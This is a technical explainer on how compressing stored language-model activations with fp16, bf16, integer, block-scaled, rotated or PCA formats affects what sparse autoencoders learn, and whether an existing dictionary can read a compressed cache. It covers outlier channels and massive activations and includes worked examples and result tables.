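# Does lossy storage of model activations distort what sparse autoencoders learn?

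## What is stored when a sparse autoencoder is trained?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, and they use dictionaries to study what a model represents and sometimes to change how it behaves. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a Qwen3 model that switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team found a strongly active direction for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the switching stopped.

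Training an SAE takes millions or billions of activation vectors. Researchers commonly compute them once and save them to disk, where they take up thousands of times more space than the original text. Rounding the saved numbers would shrink the files by half or more, but it might also change the dictionary the SAE learns.

### From an activation vector to a few latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a fixed-length list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates that list. The list at a given point in the network is called the token's activation vector, and each position in the list is called a channel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has 768 channels, and Google's Gemma 2 9B has 3,584.

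Researchers can read the vector at several points in a layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, covers three: the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both add their results. A site is one reading point in one layer of one model.

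A single channel seldom lines up with a single concept. The working hypothesis behind SAEs is that a model represents many more features than it has channels, each as a direction in the vector space, with only a few present at any one token. An SAE searches for those directions. Given an activation vector $x$ with $n$ channels, its encoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

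and its decoder tries to rebuild the vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training sets the two matrices $W$ and the two bias vectors $b$. The vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, one per latent, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation on that token. Lieberum and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for the concepts that the model may represent. The distinction matters for storage because a latent can disappear from a retrained dictionary even though the model has not changed.

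In *How Small Can We Go?*, the most direct study of lossy storage, Yeung (2026) trained SAEs with 12,288 latents on activations from GPT-2 small. The encoder turns 768 channels into 12,288 scores and sets all but the 32 largest to zero. The decoder multiplies the direction for each of those 32 latents by its score, sums the results and adds the bias.

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and SAE designs differ mainly in their choice of $\sigma$. Early SAEs used ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which sets only negative scores to zero. To get fewer active latents, researchers added an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$, to the training loss. This penalty also makes the latents that should be active weaker than they should be, an effect called shrinkage.

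TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(z_i) = z_i\,H(z_i - \theta_i),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. A score above the threshold passes through at full size. Suppose three latents score 0.2, 0.9 and 1.4. ReLU keeps all three, TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the last, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps the last two.

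JumpReLU SAEs train on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

whose second term counts the active latents. A count moves in jumps and has no usable gradient, so training relies on an approximation called a straight-through estimator. A further variant, BatchTopK, applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of tokens at once, which lets some tokens have more active latents than others. The developers of a widely used training library explain in their guide, SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, that it saves BatchTopK SAEs in JumpReLU form, so that nobody needs a batch of inputs to run one later.

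### L0, dead latents and FVU

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. In a TopK SAE, the designer sets L0 by choosing $k$. The Qwen Team, for example, released SAEs with $k$ of 50 and 100. In a JumpReLU SAE, L0 depends on the penalty $\lambda$, and the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

A dead latent is one that never or almost never activates. In practice, researchers count a latent as dead if it doesn't activate within some window of text, typically 10 million tokens according to OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to another open-source library. The number of dead latents therefore depends on how much text the researcher checks. It also depends on training, since many TopK recipes add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the other latents.

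Yeung counts a latent as live if it activates on more than 0.1% of the evaluation tokens, because rarer latents activate too seldom to give a stable correlation. In the GPT-2 small SAE, 4,860 of the 12,288 latents are live, about 40%. The others are rare or dead, and results about live latents do not cover them.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction. It divides the SAE's average squared error by the error of a trivial rival that always predicts the mean vector $\bar{x}$:

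$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. Metrics with similar names can use different denominators. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a suite of 256 SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, reports an "explained variance" that divides by the squared length of $x$ instead of the variance. The average squared length equals the variance plus $\lVert \bar{x} \rVert_2^2$, so the same SAE looks better on this measure whenever the mean is not zero.

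FVU also doesn't measure how an error affects the model. Lieberum and colleagues therefore treat it as secondary to another test, in which they replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the running model and record how much worse its next-token predictions become.

### Why anyone saves activations

Producing activation vectors requires running the language model, which is usually far larger than the SAE. Saving the vectors from a single run lets many SAEs train on them. Gemma Scope has more than 2,000 SAEs, counting every width and sparsity level, from a little over 200 sites, so each site's saved data trained about ten SAEs on average.

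OpenMOSS estimates that training an SAE on 800 million tokens from Pythia-160M, a small research model, takes about six hours if the model runs alongside and about 30 minutes if the activations are read from a saved file. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than generating them one more time. They also valued being able to retrain with new settings whenever they wanted. They thought generating activations during training made more sense when disks are small or slow, or when the researcher already knows exactly which settings to use.

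The saved file is called an activation cache, and its size is easy to work out. Gemma Scope used 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each. For one site of Gemma 2 9B and 8 billion tokens:

$$3{,}584 \times 4 = 14{,}336 \text{ bytes per token}$$

$$14{,}336 \times 8 \times 10^9 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} \approx 104 \text{ TiB}.$$

A tebibyte (TiB) is $2^{40}$ bytes, about 1.1 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues round the figure to 100 TiB. A token stored as text takes about two bytes, so the activations at this one site are about 7,000 times larger than the text they were computed from.

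Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three sites in each, and its activations take up roughly 12 pebibytes (PiB, 1,024 TiB each). The 2B and 9B models together needed about 17 PiB at 8 billion tokens per site. Some SAEs were trained on 16 billion tokens and others on the 27B model, which brought the total to about 20 PiB.

The stored activations also have to be read back quickly, because an SAE is so shallow that each training step takes very little time. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B requires reading more than 1 GiB per second, or about 75,000 vectors. The Gemma Scope team built shared servers that read each part of the data once and passed it to several training jobs.

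Compression would reduce the activations stored for the 104 TiB site to 52 TiB at 16 bits per number instead of 32. At 4 bits, they would take 13 TiB, plus a little for the scale factors that such formats need.

Some vectors are left out of training. Gemma Scope excludes padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and shuffles the remaining vectors in buckets of about a million. The Qwen Team discards vectors with extreme norms, so its SAEs never train on the most extreme values their models produce. In two of the Qwen3 models, these vectors turned up most often at the first token of a sequence.

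### Who stores what

Full 32-bit storage is the conservative choice and a common one. Gemma Scope used it throughout. SAELens defaults to float32, the standard 32-bit format, for activations, according to its configuration file, which Yeung checked on 9 August 2026. Llama Scope used the 16-bit format bfloat16 for all activations and computations. OpenMOSS also assumes 16 bits in its guide, which estimates that activations for 800 million tokens from one site of Pythia-160M take up 1.2 terabytes, at 768 channels per token and 2 bytes per channel.

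The newest large releases are less clear about storage precision. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of a successor suite for the Gemma 3 models, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times the original's total. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in the technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, that they largely kept the earlier method and describe only what differs. They mention no change in storage precision, which suggests but doesn't confirm that they used 32 bits again. The Qwen Team trained SAEs on every layer of seven Qwen models, and its account of the training doesn't name a storage format. Someone who downloads one of these dictionaries may be unable to tell how its training data was rounded, if it was rounded at all.

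### Four places where precision can be cut

Numbers can lose precision at four points between the language model and the trained sparse autoencoder, and a result about one of these points is weak evidence about the others.

The first thing stored is the model's weights, which engineers often round so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Rounding the weights changes the model slightly, so it produces different activations. According to Yeung, the closest earlier work on SAEs and rounding studied models with rounded weights.

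Precision can also be lost in the forward pass, the computation that turns text into activations. The weights may be exact, but low-precision arithmetic introduces errors that carry from one layer to the next, so the activations already contain them when they are saved. OpenMOSS strongly recommends a 16-bit forward pass, because generating activations takes up most of the training time. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) analyses models that run on more heavily rounded activations, in some cases at 3 bits. It uses TopK SAEs with 64 active latents to measure the effects of rounding, comparing what happens when selected latents of the rounded activation are left alone, set to zero or restored to their full-precision values. In that setting, the damage includes the effects of the rounded activations on the model's later layers.

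With the saved cache, the model has already finished its work. A storage format encodes each vector $x$ and later decodes it to a nearby vector $\tilde{x}$, and the SAE trains to minimize

$$\lVert \tilde{x} - \hat{x}(f(\tilde{x})) \rVert_2^2$$

plus any sparsity penalty. The rounded vector is both the input and the target. No layer of the model ever sees the error, but the SAE is under pressure to reproduce it. This is the cut at issue here.

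The last category is the SAE's own training arithmetic, which covers its matrices, its gradients and the optimizer's running averages. SAELens's developers warn that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16, but say they do not know why. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested eleven precision recipes on one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B. It concluded that the arithmetic can use quite low precision, provided the optimizer state does not.

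Lieberum and colleagues trained every Gemma Scope SAE in 32-bit precision, although He and colleagues cite that work for their own use of bfloat16. Lieberum and colleagues then ran the finished SAEs and the language model with bfloat16 weights, and found a negligible change in the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. This is good evidence that a finished dictionary can run in bfloat16, but it doesn't show whether bfloat16 training data would have produced the same dictionary. Gemma Scope also lists the effect of quantizing SAEs during training as an open problem.

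Llama Scope's 16-bit precision also comes from the forward pass at least as much as from storage. If the model computes activations in bfloat16, saving them in bfloat16 loses no further precision.

To isolate the effect of compressing the cache, Yeung ran the model once per site, saved a 32-bit master copy of the activations, and made every compressed version from that copy. Two SAEs with the same random seed therefore train on the same tokens in the same order. Decoding always returns 32-bit numbers, so the training arithmetic doesn't change either. The effect is isolated most cleanly for GPT-2 small, because the master copy for the second model, Pythia-1.4B, came from a bfloat16 forward pass and had already lost some precision.

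The experiments are also small. The basic training run uses 33 million tokens on GPT-2 small and 24.6 million on Pythia-1.4B, counting repeats, whereas each Gemma Scope SAE trained on 4 to 16 billion.

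## What does each storage format do to an activation vector?

The storage error is the difference between the decoded vector $\tilde{x}$ and the original $x$. Floating-point formats round each value with an error proportional to its size, so small values get small errors. In integer formats, all the values that share a scale get errors of about the same size. If one channel is a hundred times larger than the rest, that error can be larger than the other values.

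### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two, with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. More exponent bits widen the range, and more fraction bits make the steps between neighbouring values finer. The leading binary digit is always 1, so the format doesn't store it, and a format with $m$ fraction bits has $m + 1$ significant bits. Rounding to the nearest value changes a number by at most $2^{-(m+1)}$ of its size.

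The bit layouts in this table follow *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026), a benchmark of low-precision formats.

| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Largest value | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 24 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | 0.000006% |
| fp16 | 5 | 11 | 65,504 | 0.05% |
| bf16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 8 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | 0.4% |
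| fp8, E4M3 version | 4 | 4 | 448 | 6.25% |
| fp8, E5M2 version | 5 | 3 | 57,344 | 12.5% |

Fp16 and bf16 both store each value in 16 bits. Bf16 has the same range as fp32, but its rounding errors are eight times as large as fp16's. On residual-stream activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Yeung measured a relative L2 error (the length of the error vector divided by the length of the original) of 0.02% for fp16. Given the factor of eight, the error for bf16 should be about 0.16%.

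Fp16 has more significant bits than bf16, so it can exactly store activations from a model run in bf16, as long as the values fit fp16's range. It therefore reproduced Yeung's bf16 activations from Pythia-1.4B bit for bit.

The limited range of fp16 can be a serious problem, though, because converting a value well above 65,504 produces infinity, and a single infinite value makes the SAE's loss for that batch infinite. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 recent models on the same 5,000 text samples. They recorded values of 157,696 in Gemma 2 27B, 245,760 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, and 696,320 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. Four Qwen3.5 models stayed below 1,000. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the residual stream, a common place to train SAEs.

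Dividing every Gemma 3 27B vector by 16 before saving would prevent the overflow by reducing the peak from 696,320 to 43,520. Dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it loses no precision except in values too close to zero for fp16's exponent range. Bf16 can store the original vectors without overflow, but the values it can represent near 696,320 are 4,096 apart.

Four-bit floating point compresses activations further. According to *BATQuant* (2026), the usual version has only seven positive values: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. That range is too narrow to use alone, so each block of neighbouring channels shares a scale that multiplies all its values. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 with a power-of-two scale, and NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with an fp8 scale. With the scales included, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per channel and NVFP4 about 4.5. *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026)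 reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips support both formats. Yeung tested neither fp8 nor any block-scaled format, so their effect on a dictionary has to be inferred from their rounding errors.

### Integer rounding

Integer formats place their levels at equal distances. For $N$ bits, the common symmetric version sets the step size $\Delta$ by the largest value in the group, then stores a whole number $q_i$ for each channel:

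$$\Delta = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{2^{N-1} - 1}, \qquad q_i = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{x_i}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = q_i\,\Delta.$$

With 4 bits, $q_i$ runs from −7 to 7. With 8 bits, it runs from −127 to 127.

The error on each value lies somewhere between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$. If every error in that interval is equally likely, its variance is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}.$$

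Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and quadruples the error variance. Going from int8 to int4 makes the step 18 times larger and the variance about 330 times larger. The formula assumes the values spread over many steps. When the step is much larger than the values, they all round to zero, and each error is as large as the original value.

Much therefore depends on which values share a scale. A per-token scale covers all the channels of one vector, and a per-channel scale covers one channel across many tokens. Yeung's naive int4 and int8 use one 32-bit scale per token. A GPT-2 small vector then takes 388 bytes in int4 (384 for the channels and 4 for the scale) and 772 in int8, compared with 3,072 in fp32.

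### A token with one large channel

Suppose a vector has 768 channels, with one at 350 and the rest near plus or minus 3. Naive int4 uses a step of 350 / 7 = 50. The large channel gets the code 7 and decodes to exactly 350. The other 767 channels each have a magnitude of about 0.06 steps, so they all round to zero.

The relative L2 error for this token is only 23% because the large channel, which contributes about 95% of the vector's squared length, is stored without error.

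Naive int8 has a step of 350 / 127, or about 2.8. Any ordinary value between 1.4 and 4.1 decodes to 2.8, which keeps the sign but makes 2 and 4 indistinguishable. Fp8 uses the same number of bits but spaces its values more closely near zero. In the E4M3 version, neighbouring values are 32 apart near 350 and 0.25 apart near 3, so it stores 350 as 352 and keeps 2 and 4 exactly.

A block-scaled format limits how far the damage spreads. In MXFP4, the block that contains the large channel needs a scale of 64, the smallest power of two that brings 350 below 6. The large value becomes 384, and the other 31 values in the block become zero. The other 23 blocks have their own scales and keep their values.

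Standardizing repairs the example without adding bits per token. Say the large channel has a mean of 340 and a standard deviation of 5 across the cache, and the ordinary channels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns 350 into

$$\frac{350 - 340}{5} = 2,$$

and turns the ordinary values into plus or minus 1. The largest value is now 2, so the int4 step is 2 / 7, about 0.29. Decoding multiplies by the standard deviation again, which gives the ordinary channels a step of 0.86 in their original units instead of 50. Their error is at most 0.43.

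The gain is smaller for real tokens because some ordinary channel usually lies three or four standard deviations from its mean, which would widen the step to between 1.3 and 1.7. The format stores one mean and one standard deviation per channel for the whole cache, so they take up almost no space, but they must first be fitted to a sample of the activations.

### Remedies from low-precision inference

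Engineers met the same problem years earlier when they tried to run language models in 8-bit arithmetic. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that the large values were confined to a few channels, no more than seven in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They stored those channels in 16 bits and rounded the rest to 8. For a 13-billion-parameter model, int8 with one scale per token raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 12.45 to 16.49. Keeping the large-value channels in 16 bits brought it back to 12.46.

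Yeung's "outlier" formats use this idea. One keeps the 16 channels with the largest average size in fp16 and rounds the other 752 to 4 bits, which takes 412 bytes per token. In the worked example, removing the large channel would give the others a step of about 0.43.

*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) showed why a per-token scale is the wrong choice. A channel that is large at one token is large at nearly every token, so each token's scale has to be large enough to cover it. In the model OPT-66B, average accuracy on four tasks was 69.5% in fp16, 32.9% in int8 with per-token scales, and 69.4% in int8 with per-channel scales.

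Per-channel scales work poorly on hardware that multiplies int8 matrices, because it can apply a scale only after summing over the channels. SmoothQuant avoids this problem by dividing each large channel by a constant and multiplying the matching weights by the same constant. A storage format for cached activations can treat each channel differently, because the cache's decoder restores 32-bit numbers before any multiplication.

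The closest analogue to an activation cache is the KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found a few channels with very large magnitudes in the keys but not in the values. In Llama-2-13B, rounding the keys with per-token scales instead of per-channel scales tripled the error in the keys and increased the error in the attention scores almost fivefold.

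KIVI also stores each group's minimum and measures values from there instead of from zero. If a channel ranges from 335 to 345, symmetric int4 needs a step of 49, while measuring from the minimum needs a step of only 10 / 15, or 0.67. A per-channel scale needs many tokens, but in a running model they arrive one at a time, so KIVI leaves the latest tokens unrounded. A finished activation cache already contains all the tokens, so compressing it doesn't require this workaround.

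*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated the vectors instead. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves a vector's length but makes each new coordinate a mixture of all the old channels, so one large value spreads over all the new coordinates. *QuaRot* folded the rotation into the model's weights without changing the model's output. With 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache, Llama 2 70B's perplexity then rose by at most 0.47.

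Rotation alone would only partly help the token in the worked example. The vector has a length of about 360, so its 768 rotated coordinates have a typical size of 13. The largest is about 43, which makes the int4 step about 6. After rotating back, every channel has a typical error of about 1.8, which is better than erasing the ordinary values but still more than half their size. Standardizing works better because it subtracts the constant 340 instead of using bits to store it.

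Yeung's rotated formats standardize first and then apply one fixed random rotation. His measurements on GPT-2 small, again at layer 6, involve no SAE:

| Storage format | Bytes per token | Relative L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 1,536 | 0.02% |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 772 | 0.55% |
| int8, with 8 channels in fp16 | 780 | 0.93% |
| naive int8 | 772 | 2.7% |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 388 | 10.0% |
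| standardized int4 | 388 | 10.3% |
| naive int4 | 388 | 45.5% |

Standardizing accounts for nearly all of the improvement at 4 bits. The $\Delta^2/12$ formula and the table's 2.7% for naive int8 imply that the largest channel in GPT-2 makes up about 42% of a typical vector's length, compared with 97% in the worked example.

Yeung compressed the stored activations with zstd, a lossless compressor. Naive int4 shrank from 388 bytes per token to 146, or about 1.5 bits per channel, because so many of its codes are the same. Standardized int4 shrank only to 304 bytes per token.

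Principal component analysis (PCA) and random projection save space by storing fewer numbers instead of coarser ones. PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Yeung kept the top 256 of 768 and stored each coordinate in 2 bytes, or 512 bytes per token. This discards anything the model represents along the other 512 directions. PCA still has a smaller L2 error than naive int4, but it does more harm to a retrained dictionary.

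Random projection also keeps 256 directions but doesn't use the data to choose them. These directions capture on average only a third of a vector's squared length, so decoding along them leaves a relative error of about 82%.

### Smaller blocks and better rotations

*INT v.s. FP* (2025) compares integer and floating-point blocks by their crest factor, the largest magnitude in a block divided by the typical magnitude. Floating point's fine steps near zero help more as the crest factor rises. Integers have the smaller error up to a crest factor of 7.55 at 8 bits, 2.04 at 4 bits in blocks of 32, and 2.39 at 4 bits in NVFP4-style blocks of 16.

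In the study's data, the median crest factor was 6.2 without blocks, 2.48 in blocks of 32 and 2.16 in blocks of 16. At those medians, 4-bit floating point has a smaller error than 4-bit integers in blocks of 32, but a larger one in blocks of 16. Without blocks, the worked token has a crest factor of 27, close to the maximum for 768 channels. This suggests that small blocks would avoid most of naive int4's damage even without standardizing, although nobody in this literature trained an SAE on activations stored this way.

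For rotation, there is now a theoretical limit to compare against. Zandieh and Daliri (2025), in *TurboQuant*, rotate each vector randomly and then round every coordinate to levels chosen in advance. This works because rotated coordinates follow nearly the same bell curve whatever the original vector was. *PolyKV* (2026), which applies the method to KV caches shared between agents, gives the guarantee for vectors of length 1 at $b$ bits per coordinate:

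$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\pi}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{4^b}.$$

The constant is about 2.7, and no method can guarantee a squared error below $1/4^b$ for every vector. At 4 bits, the guarantee corresponds to a relative L2 error of 10.3% and the limit to 6.25%. Yeung's simple rotated int4 already has an error of 10.0%, though standardizing also affects that figure. A better 4-bit format could reduce the error by little more than a third, unless it uses some regularity in the activations.

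### Three kinds of large value

The word "outlier" covers several patterns, and a remedy for one can fail on another.

Outlier channels have large values at many tokens. Dettmers and colleagues count a channel as an outlier if its values reach a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. Researchers first noticed channels with extreme values in GPT-2 in 2021, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026).

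Massive activations are much larger and much rarer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, a layer's output for a short text has about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive activations. They always appear in channels 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. In GPT-2 they appear only at the first token.

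Outlier channels and massive activations don't coincide. Sun and colleagues used a definition of outlier channels close to Dettmers and colleagues' and found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of these channels contained a massive activation.

Offset channels have a large average but vary little around it. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the offset of a whole site as

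$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where $\mu$ holds the channel means and $\sigma$ the standard deviations. After normalizing each token, they found a value below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The worked example has a $\gamma$ of about 4, all of it from the one large channel. Offsets also matter for dead latents, even when storage is exact.

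A channel can be both an outlier channel and an offset channel, like the one in the example. Subtracting the mean removes an offset, and dividing by the standard deviation scales down a channel whose values vary widely around zero. Neither step corrects a massive activation, and the fitted statistics can make the problem worse.

Suppose texts are 1,024 tokens long and one channel stays near ±3, except at the first token, where it reaches 3,000. That token raises the channel's standard deviation to about 94. After standardizing, the first token still has a value of 32 in this channel, so its int4 step is 4.6 standard deviations and nearly all its other channels round to zero. At the remaining 1,023 tokens, this channel's usual values shrink to 0.03 standard deviations and also round to zero.

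Rotation doesn't solve this either. Spreading a value of 3,000 over 768 coordinates still leaves each with a typical size of 108, far above the ordinary values. *DFRot* (2024) likewise found that rotation did little to reduce the 4-bit rounding error of tokens with massive activations in Llama models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a handful of these values can dominate a shared scale and leave few levels for everything else.

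Newer models still have this problem. Chen and colleagues tested 24 models, and 20 of them have massive activations by Sun and colleagues' definition. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent massive activations by changing the architecture of models with 160 and 290 million parameters. The models still developed the large value at the first token, and pressure towards sparsity made it larger.

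But peak sizes differ widely between models. Chen and colleagues found peaks 14 to 23 times lower in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, than in ordinary models of similar size. An integer format that works on one model may therefore fail on another with the same number of channels.

### Vectors left out of the cache

The simplest way to deal with an extreme vector is to leave it out. Gemma Scope excludes start and end markers, and Qwen-Scope filters out vectors based on their norm. Both lose all the data in the vectors they remove, but this loss doesn't appear in any measure of rounding error.

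How much excluding a token matters depends on the token. In a standard language model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. A start marker in first position therefore has the same vector in every text, and excluding it loses only that one vector, which could be stored separately. An end marker's vector varies with the text that precedes it. If a model runs without a start marker, the first position holds an ordinary word, and excluding it removes real data.

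Excluding the first position also doesn't reliably remove the massive activations. These values typically concentrate variance along a single direction, and Delisle and Tan (2026) measured that direction's share of the variance in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Leaving out the first position reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B without a start marker, the massive activations are at the first full stop. Adding the marker moves them to the first position.

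Filtering by norm removes these vectors wherever they occur, but it can also remove activations at words that a researcher cares about. In several models, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, Sun and colleagues found massive activations at commas and at words such as "and" and "of". A dictionary trained without those vectors has had no chance to learn to reconstruct them, but they will be in its input when anyone runs it on whole texts.

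Reconstructing massive activations badly can make a model much less accurate. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero in one layer, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their average values left accuracy unchanged. The model therefore depends on these values, even though they carry almost no information about the text.

A cache could also keep the extreme vectors at higher precision. *DFRot* did this in a running model, keeping tokens with massive activations in fp16 and rounding the rest to 4 bits. For GPT-2 small, storing one token in 1,024 as fp16 would raise the average size from int4's 388 bytes per token to about 389. The means and standard deviations would have to be fitted without the fp16 tokens, so that their extreme values don't distort the scale for the rest.

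## Can an existing dictionary read a compressed cache?

Many researchers save activations for use with an SAE they have already trained. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran trained SAEs over 10 million tokens to find out what each latent responds to. For each latent, they picked 40 short passages that activated it and asked a language model to describe what the passages had in common.

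Compressing the cache changes an existing SAE's input but not the SAE itself. The results remain useful as long as the same latents activate at the same tokens with similar strength. On GPT-2 small, this holds when activations are stored in 16, 8 or 6 bits. It also holds in 4 bits if the format handles outlier channels, but naive int4 disturbs the activations of most latents.

### The frozen-dictionary test

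Yeung took the TopK SAE he had trained on 33 million tokens of uncompressed activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with $k = 32$. He ran it on 500,000 new tokens, once with the original vectors and once with vectors decoded from each compressed format. If a latent's activation at token $t$ is $a_t$ on the original vector and $b_t$ on the decoded one, its score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}.$$

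The procedure comes from *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026), which applied it to models with rounded weights. Duan counts a latent as survived if its score is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. Yeung uses the same bands and, like Duan, scores only live latents.

A correlation of 0.9 still allows noticeable changes. Suppose a latent is rarely active and always at the same strength. If some of its activations disappear and an equal number appear at other tokens, the correlation roughly equals the share that stayed in place. The latent can therefore lose one activation in ten and gain as many false ones before the correlation falls below 0.9. Real activations vary in strength, but Paulo and colleagues point out that whether a latent is on or off could account for most of its variance. Correlation also ignores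 scale, so a format that halved every activation of a latent would still give a correlation of 1.

Yeung checked the method by comparing a cache with itself, which gave a correlation of exactly 1. Shifting one copy by a single token reduced the correlation to between 0.15 and 0.38.

These are the results for GPT-2 layer 6:

| Storage format | Mean correlation | Live latents above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
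| fp16 | 0.99997 | 100.0% |
| naive int8 | 0.996 | 100.0% |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 0.985 | 100.0% |
| naive int6 | 0.983 | 99.9% |
| int4, with 16 channels in fp16 | 0.982 | 99.9% |
| naive int4 | 0.840 | 36.7% |
| PCA to 256 dimensions | 0.810 | 37.2% |
| random projection to 256 dimensions | 0.580 | 4.6% |

Int4 with standardization and rotation scores slightly higher than naive int6, although it uses 388 bytes per token instead of 580. The rotation adds almost nothing here, since standardized int4 without it also has a mean of 0.985.

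Naive int4 leaves about 3,080 of the 4,860 live latents at or below 0.9. Most of these are probably degraded, because with a mean of 0.84, at most 24% of live latents can fall below 0.5.

The damage is much worse in Pythia-1.4B, where Yeung used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and the same $k$, trained on 24.6 million tokens. Naive int4 gave a mean correlation of 0.56 at layer 8 and 0.16 at layer 16. The second figure is about as low as the correlations from the one-token shift. Standardized and rotated int4 gave 0.987 at both layers, so 4 bits are enough for these SAEs if the format scales the channels properly.

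### Why latents switch on and off

The storage error is $e = \tilde{x} - x$, and latent $i$'s encoder score is $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$. The error changes this score by $w_i \cdot e$. As long as the same 32 latents still have the highest scores, each of their activations changes by that amount, so doubling the error doubles the change.

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes how an SAE divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each set of active latents. Within each region, the SAE is an affine function (a linear map plus a constant). At the border between two regions, the output of a TopK or JumpReLU SAE jumps, but the output of a plain ReLU SAE does not, because a latent's activation has already shrunk to zero by the time it switches off.

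For example, take a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ and four latents:

| Latent | Original score | Change from rounding | New score | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | +0.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| B | 1.3 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| C | 1.2 | +0.1 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding moves three scores by the same small amount. Latent A changes by 2%, while B disappears and C takes its place.

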